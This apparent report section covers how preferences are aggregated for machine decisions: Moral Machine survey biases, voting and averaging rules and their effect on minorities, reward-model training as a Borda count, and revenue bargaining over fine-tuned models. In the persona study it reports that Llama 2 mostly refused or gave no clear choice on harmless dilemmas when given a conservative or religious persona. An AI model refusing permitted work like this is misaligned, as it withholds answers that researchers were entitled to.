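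Passengers cannot jaywalk, so comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would mix the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of crossing legally or illegally. The researchers therefore estimated the preference for pedestrians only from dilemmas without traffic signals. The table gives all nine effects, as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list them in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*.

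| Users tended to spare | Rather than | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 |
| Younger characters | Older characters | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Characters of higher status | Characters of lower status | 0.35 |
| Fit characters | Large characters | 0.16 |
| Female characters | Male characters | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
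| Those who live if the car stays on course | Those who live if it swerves | 0.06 |

The ranking depends partly on the design. The researchers later added a few dilemmas with similar characters on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of these results. They expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and sex, because a user cannot favour a type of character that is on both sides. They also expected it to increase the effect of lawfulness. Age would then have an effect of about 0.25 and rank below lawfulness.

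### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries, then repeatedly merged the countries with the most similar profiles until three large clusters remained.

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its users had a much weaker preference for younger and higher-status characters. The Southern cluster covers most of Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence. Its users favoured the young, the fit and women more strongly than users elsewhere, and were less inclined to put humans before pets.

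Rescaling exaggerates these differences. Before rescaling, the age effect ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across countries, and the status effect from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Users in every country therefore favoured young and high-status characters, though the strength of these preferences varied.

The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its users' choices tended to differ from those of American users (correlation 0.49). When the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters instead of three, Vietnam unexpectedly fell into the same cluster as Britain and the United States. The site had no Vietnamese version, so its users in Vietnam may have been unusually likely to read English and to share the views of people abroad.

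### Who answered

After a session, users could fill in a survey about themselves. Of the roughly 586,000 people whose details are available, 27% were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France were among the countries with the most users. National samples in the country analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. Users could share their results on social networks, so some visitors probably came through friends much like themselves.

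Awad and colleagues compared subgroups, such as men and women, or conservatives and progressives, to check whether the make-up of the sample mattered. Every subgroup leaned the same way on all nine attributes, though women favoured female characters more than men did. However, the "older" subgroup was the oldest quarter of the respondents. This quarter began at about age 32, according to Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), who reused the survey data in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of what people over 70 think of a car that favours the young.

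The researchers also sorted Americans into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, then used importance weighting to make the American sample match the census. They dropped twenty cells that had no users, which held less than 4% of the census sample. The strong effects barely changed, and only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. They did not repeat this analysis for the other 129 countries.

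Like the weights for UK Biobank, these weights cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, retired women on low incomes who play an online game about car crashes may differ from those who don't.

There is also no neutral way to combine countries. Counting every country equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting countries by population lets India and China dominate. Awad and colleagues kept the mix of countries in their sample and treated their users as representative of people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early. This at least specifies a population, as Chasalow and Levy advise, but it leaves out people who have no interest in the technology and could still be hit by a driverless car.

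### Why millions of volunteers are not enough

The standard error of the age effect is very small (0.0008), but it accounts only for chance variation in who took part. Adding volunteers reduces the standard error but, as with UK Biobank, does not correct the bias that arises when people's views are linked to their chance of taking part.

Suppose half of a population wants cars to favour children, and these people are twice as likely as everyone else to visit the website. Two thirds of the visitors will then hold this view. With 1,000 visitors, the estimate will be about 67%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A million visitors will reduce the standard error to 0.05 points, but the estimate will still be about 67%. A random sample of just 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, but its estimates centre on the true value of 50%, so it will almost always be closer to the truth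 than the estimate from a million visitors.

Comparisons between countries may be more reliable than the figures for any one country, if the same sort of person visits the site everywhere. Awad and colleagues see the link with cultural distance as a sign that their data are sound. But in countries where few people are online or read one of the site's ten languages, visitors are probably less typical of the population.

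### Similar questions, more balanced samples

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, put a similar dilemma to 1,317 Swedes from a sample stratified by age, sex and education. The respondents' average age was 49, and 54% were men. In the dilemma, a rock falls in front of a driverless car, which can carry on and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians on a crossing.

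When everyone was an adult and nobody had broken a rule, 78% of choices spared the pedestrians. The share rose to 89% when the pedestrians were children and fell to 61% when they were crossing on a red light. The average respondent would let the car kill a single adult pedestrian only if this saved about four passengers. The threshold was about two passengers if the pedestrian was jaywalking and about six if the pedestrian was a child.

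These answers support the Moral Machine's findings about the young and the law-abiding, but the Swedes favoured pedestrians far more. On the website, the effects for pedestrians (0.10) and for staying on course (0.06) add up to 0.16, which would mean sparing the pedestrians in about 58% of comparable cases. Different samples may explain part of this gap, but the tasks also differed. The Swedes considered one situation with varying numbers of people, and the researchers told them to judge it as impartial spectators. Only about half of the 2,500 people invited gave usable answers, so self-selection could have affected this sample too.

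Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, came closer to a replication. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples that roughly matched each country on age, sex and ethnicity. About half the respondents had to say which of two kinds of people a car should kill to save the other, and they tended to favour saving the same kinds as the website's users did.

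The percentages were very different, however. In this survey, 87.7% of people chose to save women rather than men, whereas an effect of 0.12 means the website's users spared the female side in only 56% of dilemmas. Someone with a slight preference for saving women will choose them when sex is the only difference, but may decide on other grounds when one side is also jaywalking.

### When people can choose equality

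Bigman and Gray gave the other half of their respondents a third option, to treat the two kinds of people equally. Most chose it on nearly every question. In a second survey of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table shows the results for three of the questions.

| Question | Two options only | Chose equality, first survey | Chose equality, second survey |
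|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people? | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Women or men? | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| More people or fewer? | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In a third survey, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, to one that also considered features such as age, sex and status. Bigman and Gray point out that if researchers forced people to choose between killing Black and white pedestrians, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars.

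Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the first survey's equality option was the only one that did not mention killing. They note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions in a second survey with different wording. Some of this fall may be due to the change in sample, because the second survey used an online convenience sample of Americans, while the first used more balanced samples from two countries.

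The reply also reports unpublished data from the website. After a session, users could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course. It was also the most common answer for social status, although the same users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters. For species, number, age and lawfulness, most users kept a clear preference.

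The sliders started at positions that reflected each user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They also point out that "equally" could mean either ignoring personal features or choosing at random. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time, but hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted to save fewer people.

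Awad and colleagues argue that users who considered age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. But it would disappear only if almost everyone ignored age. If 49% of users always spared the younger side and the other 51% paid no attention to age, the effect would be 0.49. In Bigman and Gray's second survey, 38.8% wanted cars to save children and 61.1% wanted equal treatment, which by the same reasoning would give an effect of about 0.39. The same average effect can come from a slight preference that everyone shares or a strong one that half the users hold, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

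Bigman and Gray's first survey helps to separate two possible faults, asking the wrong people and asking the wrong question. More balanced samples leaned the same way as the website's users when they faced the same forced choice, which suggests that the users were not the main problem. That evidence comes mainly from the United States and Britain, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. Bigman and Gray assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so differences between people cannot explain why most chose equality when that option was available. A representative sample would not have corrected a fault in the question, just as recruiting more women would not have corrected the hearing-loss form that had no entry for homemakers.

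### Survey answers and moral facts

Even a survey that reached everyone and offered every possible answer would record only what people think, which may not be what is right. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using Moral Machine data as a benchmark, a dataset and score that developers use to compare systems. A car would score well by matching the survey answers, so the score would measure agreement with the average respondent. Developers who treat it as a measure of ethical behaviour are using survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

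LaCroix adds that philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. In a 1967 discussion of abortion, Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Its purpose was to compare people's reactions to similar cases and find a principle that explained the differences. Someone who doubts that moral facts exist might reply that public acceptability is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts this, but says that researchers often present measures of public acceptability as measures of ethics itself.

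The philosopher John Harris rejects the project, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues respond that majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers, whose judgments also shift with the order and wording of cases. They argue that public preferences can legitimately shape the law in a democracy, within constitutional limits.

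They do see a problem when a majority decides the fate of an identifiable minority, and give the example of a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should spare the elderly or the young. The Moral Machine was close to the reverse case, since its users were mostly young adults and few of the elderly people who would lose from a preference for the young took part.

Awad and colleagues did not present their results as definitive. They noted that German guidelines from 2017 prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, and said that officials who adopt such a rule should be ready to explain it when a car kills a child. Three of the researchers soon helped propose a voting system that would turn the survey answers into decisions.

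### Language models with a persona

Kim and colleagues later put 10,000 of the same dilemmas to the language models GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, first without a persona and then with each of 14, such as "a conservative person" or "a man". For each persona, they calculated the nine effects and measured the distance between these and the effects for the matching subgroup of the website's users. The distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, so 0 would be a perfect match.

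Without a persona, GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.85 from the average of all users. With a persona, its distance from the matching subgroup ranged from 0.71 for older people to 1.16 for progressives. Conservative and progressive users had given similar answers, but GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. The conservative persona favoured high-status characters, while the progressive persona favoured low-status ones. A developer who used personas in place of real participants could therefore introduce a political divide that hardly existed among the website's users.

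Kim and colleagues tried only one way of wording the personas, and the models are now old. Only 7% of Llama 2's responses as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person were usable, because it usually refused to answer or gave no clear choice.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) proposes using several personas for each country to bring a model closer to that country's Moral Machine results. When the personas disagree about a dilemma, the method makes smaller adjustments beyond their consensus. But the personas are simulated, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that simulated people can disagree much more than real ones.

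A model can also match the majority's preference and still misrepresent how people answered. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models align closely with the website's average preferences but exaggerate them, answering almost deterministically. Users spared the older side about a quarter of the time, and a model that always spares the younger side doesn't reflect those answers.

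*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also scores models by their distance from the website's average effects. A model that ignored age, status, fitness and sex but matched the users perfectly on the other five attributes would have a distance of √(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.63, not far below GPT-4o's 0.85. A model therefore scores worse for ignoring personal features, even though about nine in ten people in Bigman and Gray's third survey wanted a car to ignore them.

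## Mathematical models of voting: what happens to a minority that is included

### From 18 million answers to one rule

The Moral Machine was created to study people's judgments. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used its data, 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 users, to build a rule that a car could follow.

Their system describes each option in a dilemma by 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the victims of each character type, and one gives the total. The other two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. A preference vector is a list of 23 weights, one for each number. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding the results gives the option's score, and a voter tends to prefer the option with the higher score:

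chance of choosing X over Z = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as X's lead grows. For each user, the researchers found the weights that made that user's actual choices most probable. They then averaged the 1.3 million weight vectors, and the car would choose whichever option scored highest under the average. They did the averaging in advance because a car in an emergency has only a split second to decide. They meant the rule for cases where the car cannot avoid a crash and the law does not settle what it should do.

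Suppose seven voters in ten give each girl killed a weight of −2 and each elderly man −1, and the other three reverse these weights. The average weights are −1.7 and −1.3. If the car must kill one girl or one elderly man, it kills the man, as the seven want. But if it must kill three girls or four elderly men, the options score −5.1 and −5.2, so it kills the girls. The seven would have won a majority vote on this case, but they lose under averaging because their scores for the two options differ by only 2 points, while those of the other three differ by 5. Averaging can therefore give a minority an outcome that it would not get by majority vote.

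Noothigattu and colleagues checked the average against a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. On 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each, the average picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual voters' models 98.2% of the time. But with two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so a rule that always sided with the majority would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether minorities get a reasonable share of decisions.

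The researchers also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once they have the averaged model. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking, chooses the option with the highest average score. But the theorem applies to the averaged model, which no longer contains separate groups.

### The minority's share of contested cases

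Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how averaging affects a minority. In their model, voters belong to two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The minority makes up a fraction m < 1/2 of the voters. A case is contested if the groups prefer different options. In all other cases the average agrees with both groups, so only contested cases show who has influence.

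A voter's choice between two options depends on the first option's list of numbers minus the second's, pictured as an arrow. The voter prefers the first option if the arrow points within 90° of the voter's preference vector. Only the preference vector's direction affects the choice, so the angle between two voters' vectors measures how much the voters disagree. Feffer and colleagues assume that the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. Two voters whose vectors are φ degrees apart then choose differently when the arrow falls in either of two wedges, each φ degrees wide, which happens in 2φ/360, or φ/180, of all cases.

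Now let φ be the angle between the two groups' vectors, and ψ the angle between the average and the majority's vector. The average goes against the majority in ψ/180 of cases, and in all of these it sides with the minority. Dividing this by φ/180, the fraction of cases that are contested, gives

minority's share of contested cases = ψ / φ

If both vectors have the same length, ψ follows from

tan ψ = m × sin φ / (1 − m + m × cos φ)

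With m = 0.3 and φ = 90°, tan ψ is 0.3 / 0.7, so ψ is 23.2°. The minority wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26%, of contested cases when everyone answers honestly.

| Angle between the groups | Cases that are contested | Angle from majority to average | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
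| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

A minority of 30% thus wins nearly 30% of contested cases when disagreement is mild, and far fewer when the groups disagree about most things. When the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's votes mostly cancel part of the majority's vector. This shortens the average without changing its direction much, and only the direction affects the car's choice. At any angle below 180°, the minority still does better than it would if the groups voted on each case, because it would then lose every contested one.

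### When the groups answer strategically

Voters who know the rule may get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game in which each group can report any vector of length one and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector. An outcome is stable, or a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, if neither group can do better by changing only its own report.

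Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly along its own true vector. Suppose m = 0.3, the angle is 90° and the minority is honest. The majority tilts its reported vector away from the minority's by arcsin(0.3 / 0.7) = 25.4°. Its sideways pull is then 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, which cancels the minority's opposite pull of 0.3. The minority's share of contested cases falls from 26% to zero. The minority cannot recover by exaggerating, because a vector at right angles to the result already pulls as hard as possible.

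A stable outcome exists only if

φ < 180° − arcsin(m / (1 − m))

which is about 154.6° when m is 0.3. Below that angle the majority wins every contested case, even if the groups' true preferences are only a few degrees apart. At or above it, one group always has a reason to change its report, so the model does not predict how much the minority gets. The limit is 173.6° for a minority of 10% but 125.1° for one of 45%, so instability is likelier when the groups are close in size.

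Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members do not need to coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. This seems to overestimate how much effort individuals would make, since one voter among 1.3 million barely moves the average and few would bother to work out a false answer and then express it through 13 dilemmas. The result is more plausible for organised campaigns, or for small panels whose members know each other's views. Users of the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, but that could change if people knew that real cars would follow its results.

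### How well the assumptions hold

Feffer and colleagues chose two uniform groups to make the mechanism clear, and do not claim that real groups are uniform. Differences within a group reduce its influence on the average. If half of the minority leans 30° to one side of the group's central view and half leans 30° to the other, their combined vector is cos 30° ≈ 0.87 times as long as that of a united group of the same size, so they pull the average about 13% less. The same is true of the majority, so a united minority facing a divided majority can do better than the table suggests.

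Real disagreements can also be much smaller than those at the bottom of the table. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, compared 137 preference vectors derived from Moral Machine data. The angle between two vectors averaged 21° and was at most 54°. Even at 54°, an honest minority of 30% would win nearly 29% of contested cases, so honest averaging does little harm in this data. Opinions differed more on who should receive a donated kidney. Among 404 people's vectors, the average angle was 57° and the largest was 147°. At 147°, a 30% minority would win only about 14% of contested cases.

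The assumption of evenly spread alternatives is harder to defend, because real crashes may raise the same dispute repeatedly. In the earlier example, the two groups' vectors are 37° apart, and the formula predicts that the three dissenting voters win 29% of contested cases. But if every contested crash involved one girl and one elderly man, the dissenters would lose every case. How much a minority wins therefore depends on which cases occur as well as on how people vote.

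The voters' true vectors are also unknown. Users of the Moral Machine gave about 14 answers each, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In one of Noothigattu and colleagues' simulations, with 20 attributes and five options, the winner computed from fitted vectors matched the true winner 74.6% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 88.2% after 100. They point to later work that improves predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. This assumption lets everyone's answers help fit each vector, but it also pulls the fitted vectors of voters who gave few answers towards the common pattern, which could hide a minority's disagreement.

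Fitted vectors also differ in length, whereas Feffer and colleagues give every vector a length of one. Someone who answers consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and therefore has more influence on a plain average.

### Medians, lotteries and discussion

Statisticians often replace an average with a median to limit the influence of extreme values. One version takes the median of each weight separately. No single voter can gain by lying under this rule, although a group acting together sometimes can. With two uniform groups, the median of each weight is the majority's value, so the majority wins every contested case, even when everyone is honest and the minority is 49%. The same happened when a model minimised absolute distance.

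Drawing one voter at random and using that person's vector gives the minority its exact share on average, because the chance of drawing one of its members is m. It also removes the incentive to lie, since any voter's report might become the rule. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who find the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. If one draw set the rule for all cars, a 30% minority would have a 30% chance of winning every contested case and a 70% chance of winning none. With a new draw for each crash, it would win about 30% of contested cases over time, but two identical crashes could end differently.

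Baharav and colleagues found a fixed rule that is proportional without a lottery. Their angular mean is the vector that minimises the sum, over all groups, of the group's share times its squared angle from that vector. With two groups, this vector lies at an angle of m × φ from the majority's, so the minority wins exactly a fraction m of contested cases. For m = 0.3 and φ = 150°, the angle is 45° instead of 18.8°, and the minority wins 30% of contested cases instead of 12.5%.

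For more than two groups, they proved that the angular mean agrees with each group on a share of all pairs of options at least as large as the group's share of the voters. This guarantee is weaker than the one for two groups, because it also counts pairs on which everyone agrees. The original Moral Machine data had 137 voters, so each was entitled to agreement on less than 1% of pairs. Every rule they tested agreed with the least satisfied voter on about 81%. The rules differed only when the researchers kept just the two attributes that divided voters most. The ordinary average then gave the least satisfied voter about 0.4 times the agreement that voter was entitled to, and the angular mean gave 1.9 times.

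If two groups want exactly opposite things, no vector between theirs is a compromise, so the angular mean has to give weight to some attribute that neither group cares about. That attribute then determines which cases the minority wins, much as a lottery would. Groups can also manipulate the rule by misreporting their preferences. With m = 0.3, an honest minority and a true angle of 90° between the two vectors, a majority that reported a vector 38.6° farther from the minority's than its true one would again win every contested case.

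A rule that changes voters' weights as it ranks can do better than any fixed vector. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Baharav and colleagues also tested, ranks a batch of options by repeatedly choosing the Borda winner and then reducing the weight of the voters who contributed to that win. It protected minorities best in most of the high-disagreement tests, but its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are in the batch.

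All these methods take people's preferences as given. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining votes with deliberation, citing findings that the combination can produce better outcomes than voting alone. Discussion might reduce the angle between groups, or lead them to add an option that the designers left out, such as equal treatment, which most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose. The model cannot predict how often either would happen. People who dominate a meeting might also shift the minority's views towards their own.

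### Who turns up

In these formulas, m is the minority's share of the voters, which may be smaller than its share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but takes part at half the rate of everyone else. Its share of the voters is then 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. At an angle of 90°, this lowers its share of contested cases from 26% to 13%, and at 150° from 12.5% to 5%.

*Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (Garg, 2025) reviews public systems in which unequal participation affects who gets what. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund. Turnout is sometimes 5% or less, and in New York fewer than 100,000 people vote, out of almost 8 million residents over the age of ten. Studies have found unequal turnout by race, education and home ownership, but the evidence on how this affects spending is mixed. Deliberative panels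 have the same problem, because they may meet for several days and some people find it much harder than others to volunteer or stay to the end. Organisers can partly correct this by choosing a balanced panel from the volunteers.

New York's system for reporting problems such as potholes and fallen trees receives over 3 million requests a year. An area may have few reports because it has few problems or because its residents are less likely to report them. To separate these explanations, Garg and co-authors used repeated reports of the same incident to estimate how quickly residents reported it. Under similar conditions, reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger proportion of white residents.

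Requests for new street trees show how this can misdirect a service. Between 2015 and 2024, after allowing for population, richer areas made more requests, and areas more vulnerable to heat made fewer. The city has stopped taking requests and now prioritises the neighbourhoods most at risk from heat. In this case, ignoring stated preferences probably does more for the people who made no requests than counting requests did.

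Garg proposes that cities keep using the preferences of people who take part, while guaranteeing an adequate service to those who don't. The city could decide how many trees to plant in each neighbourhood according to need, and let residents' requests influence the exact locations. The American charity network Feeding America does something similar when it distributes donations through auctions. Large food banks have staff to bid, and small ones can describe their needs to an employee who bids for them. Such defaults protect non-participants only if the people who set them understand what non-participants need, and deciding what counts as adequate is a political choice.

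### Voting rules in language-model training

Developers of chatbots also combine many people's judgments, often without choosing a voting rule. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the answers people preferred, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that this method settles disagreements between raters only implicitly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that if developers pool the raters' comparisons, a group's influence grows with its share of the data.

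In the usual reward model, an answer with score r_1 beats one with score r_2 with probability e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)). Siththaranjan and co-authors showed in 2024 that fitting these scores ranks the answers as a Borda count would. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a chatbot trained only to maximise the score always gives the first. In practice, developers usually also penalise the chatbot for departing too far from its behaviour before this training, which reduces the effect.

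With three or more answers, a Borda count can favour a compromise. Suppose 60% of people rank a blunt answer first, a neutral one second and a gentle one third, while 40% rank them neutral, gentle, blunt. Per 100 people, the blunt answer gets 120 points, the neutral one 140 and the gentle one 40. The neutral answer wins although 60% prefer the blunt one. If the developers had left out the gentle answer, which is nobody's favourite, the blunt answer would have won by 60 to 40. The minority's result can therefore depend on which answers the developers ask people to compare.

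How developers collect the comparisons also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the standard method follows the majority on every pair of answers if only one person labels each comparison.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues looked for a proportional alternative. Letting a randomly drawn voter choose the answer would be proportional, but developers cannot reproduce that rule from the percentage of people who prefer each answer in each pair, because pooling the comparisons discards information the rule needs. If half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and A is the favourite of half. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favourite.

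The method instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who favour each answer. If an answer gets only 40% support against its strongest rival, it can be the favourite of at most 40% of people. The chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to this limit. In the example with blunt and gentle answers, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%, which match the true shares. In general, though, the limits overstate the size of some groups.

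The table compares this method with standard ones. The win rate is how often people prefer the result to a baseline, which was a random choice for films and the original model for the other tests. The lowest share describes the group that does worst. It is how often the system gives that group's favourite, divided by the group's share of the population, so a value of 1 would be fully proportional.

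| Test | Win rate, standard | Win rate, proportional | Lowest share, standard | Lowest share, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Answers by expertise | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Answers by style | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The film rankings came from real people. The colour preferences were random numbers, and the language model GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons in the last two tests, so results based on them provide little evidence about real groups of users.

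A chatbot that gives answers in proportion to their popularity also spreads dissatisfaction across both groups without reducing it. If 70% of users want one answer and 30% another, always giving the first satisfies 70% of them. Choosing between the answers at random in those proportions satisfies only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% on average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting the model to each user instead. This is possible when each person receives a separate answer, but not when a single decision affects several people, as when a self-driving car must hit one of two people.

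Some developers have chosen the rule explicitly. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries in an international opinion survey as groups and trained a small language model to predict their answers. They combined the countries' scores by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by giving more weight to countries the model had served badly. The last rule often did well, but many differences between the rules were tiny. On one measure of equality between countries, where 1 is perfect, all four rules scored 0.98 or 0.99. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups unusually easy.

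When a language model does the scoring, the weights given to different people can be unstable. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes, then rewrote each plan in 55 ways without changing its content. In one test, Gemini-3-Flash assigned each traveller a weight, and the weights shifted with the wording. With eight travellers, these shifts moved a plan's score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, and by about 38% or more in one case in twenty. The shifts explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, but could still change which of two similar plans scored higher. Zheng and colleagues remove this source of error by fixing each person's weight from the original request, before the model scores any plan.

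## Bargaining models: who adapts a general system, and for whom

Voting rules decide what a single model should do for everyone. But a company that builds a general model often leaves other firms to adapt it for hospitals, law offices or speakers of a particular language. Which versions exist then depends on negotiations over money between these firms, not on a vote, and any of them can refuse a deal.

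### Three ways to settle a bargain

In economics, a bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements, and each has a known fallback if talks fail. Suppose two firms have three possible agreements and earn nothing if they fail to agree.

| Agreement | Firm A gets | Firm B gets | Total | Product | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 | 20 |
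| Y | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2,400 | 40 |
| Z | 45 | 45 | 90 | 2,025 | 45 |

The utilitarian solution is X, the agreement with the largest total. The egalitarian solution is Z, the agreement that gives the worse-off party the most. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is Y, the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

A party can get more under Nash's rule if its fallback improves. If firm A could earn 40 elsewhere, its gains from the three agreements would be 50, 20 and 5. Multiplied by firm B's gains, these would give 1,000, 800 and 225, so X would win. B would get 20 instead of 40, although neither B nor the agreements had changed.

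### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, applied these solutions to a general developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model. Their game has three steps:

1. The firms agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue. The specialist keeps 1 − δ.
2. The developer builds the model to a performance level q0.
3. The specialist improves it to q1 and sells it.

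In the simplest version, revenue equals q1. The developer's cost is c0 × q0², and the specialist's is c1 × (q1 − q0)², so each further improvement costs more than the last. Each firm stops investing when a little more performance would cost as much as it adds to that firm's share of the revenue, which gives

q0 = δ / (2 × c0)

q1 = q0 + (1 − δ) / (2 × c1)

With an equal split (δ = 0.5) and equal costs (c0 = c1 = 1), q0 is 0.25 and q1 is 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of about 0.19. If the specialist's cost is four times as high (c1 = 4), the specialist adds only 0.0625 to performance, and q1 falls to about 0.31. The specialist's profit falls by a quarter, to about 0.14. The developer's profit halves, to about 0.09, because it spends the same amount on a product that earns less.

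The bargaining solutions then disagree about how to split the revenue. With equal costs, all three choose δ = 0.5. With c1 = 4, all three give the developer more than half:

| Solution | δ | q0 | q1 | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal split) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Nash | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
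| Utilitarian | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Even a specialist who could dictate the terms would give the developer 43% of the revenue, because a developer with no share would build nothing. Laufer and colleagues propose the bargaining solutions as ways firms ought to share revenue, and do not claim that firms follow them.

The utilitarian split produces the best product in the table, but the specialist contributes only 0.025 of its performance. In the game, general work and adaptation are equally useful to the customer, which is doubtful for people who speak a language the general model handles poorly. If only a fifth of the developer's work carried over to these customers, and both firms invested as in the table, performance for them would be slightly lower under the utilitarian split, which is best for the firms together, than under the equal split (0.105 against 0.113).

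### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

A general model can have many potential specialists, each with its own market. Laufer and colleagues showed that two conditions largely determine what each of them does. Let r(q) be the revenue in a specialist's market at performance q, and φ(q) the specialist's cost of reaching q. The rates at which these rise with performance are r′ and φ′. The conditions, both checked at q0, where the specialist has not yet improved anything, are

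(1 − δ) × r(q0) > φ(q0)

(1 − δ) × r′(q0) > φ′(q0)

The first means that the specialist's share of revenue would cover its fixed costs, such as licences or staff, even if it sold the model unchanged. The second means that a small improvement would pay for itself.

| Fixed costs covered? | Small improvement pays? | What the specialist does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes: improves the model and sells it |
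| Yes | No | Free-rides: sells the model unchanged |
| No | Yes | Contributes or abstains |
| No | No | Abstains: stays out of the market |

In the third row, the specialist contributes only if some larger improvement would bring in more than its total cost. The result assumes that profit has a single peak as the specialist invests more.

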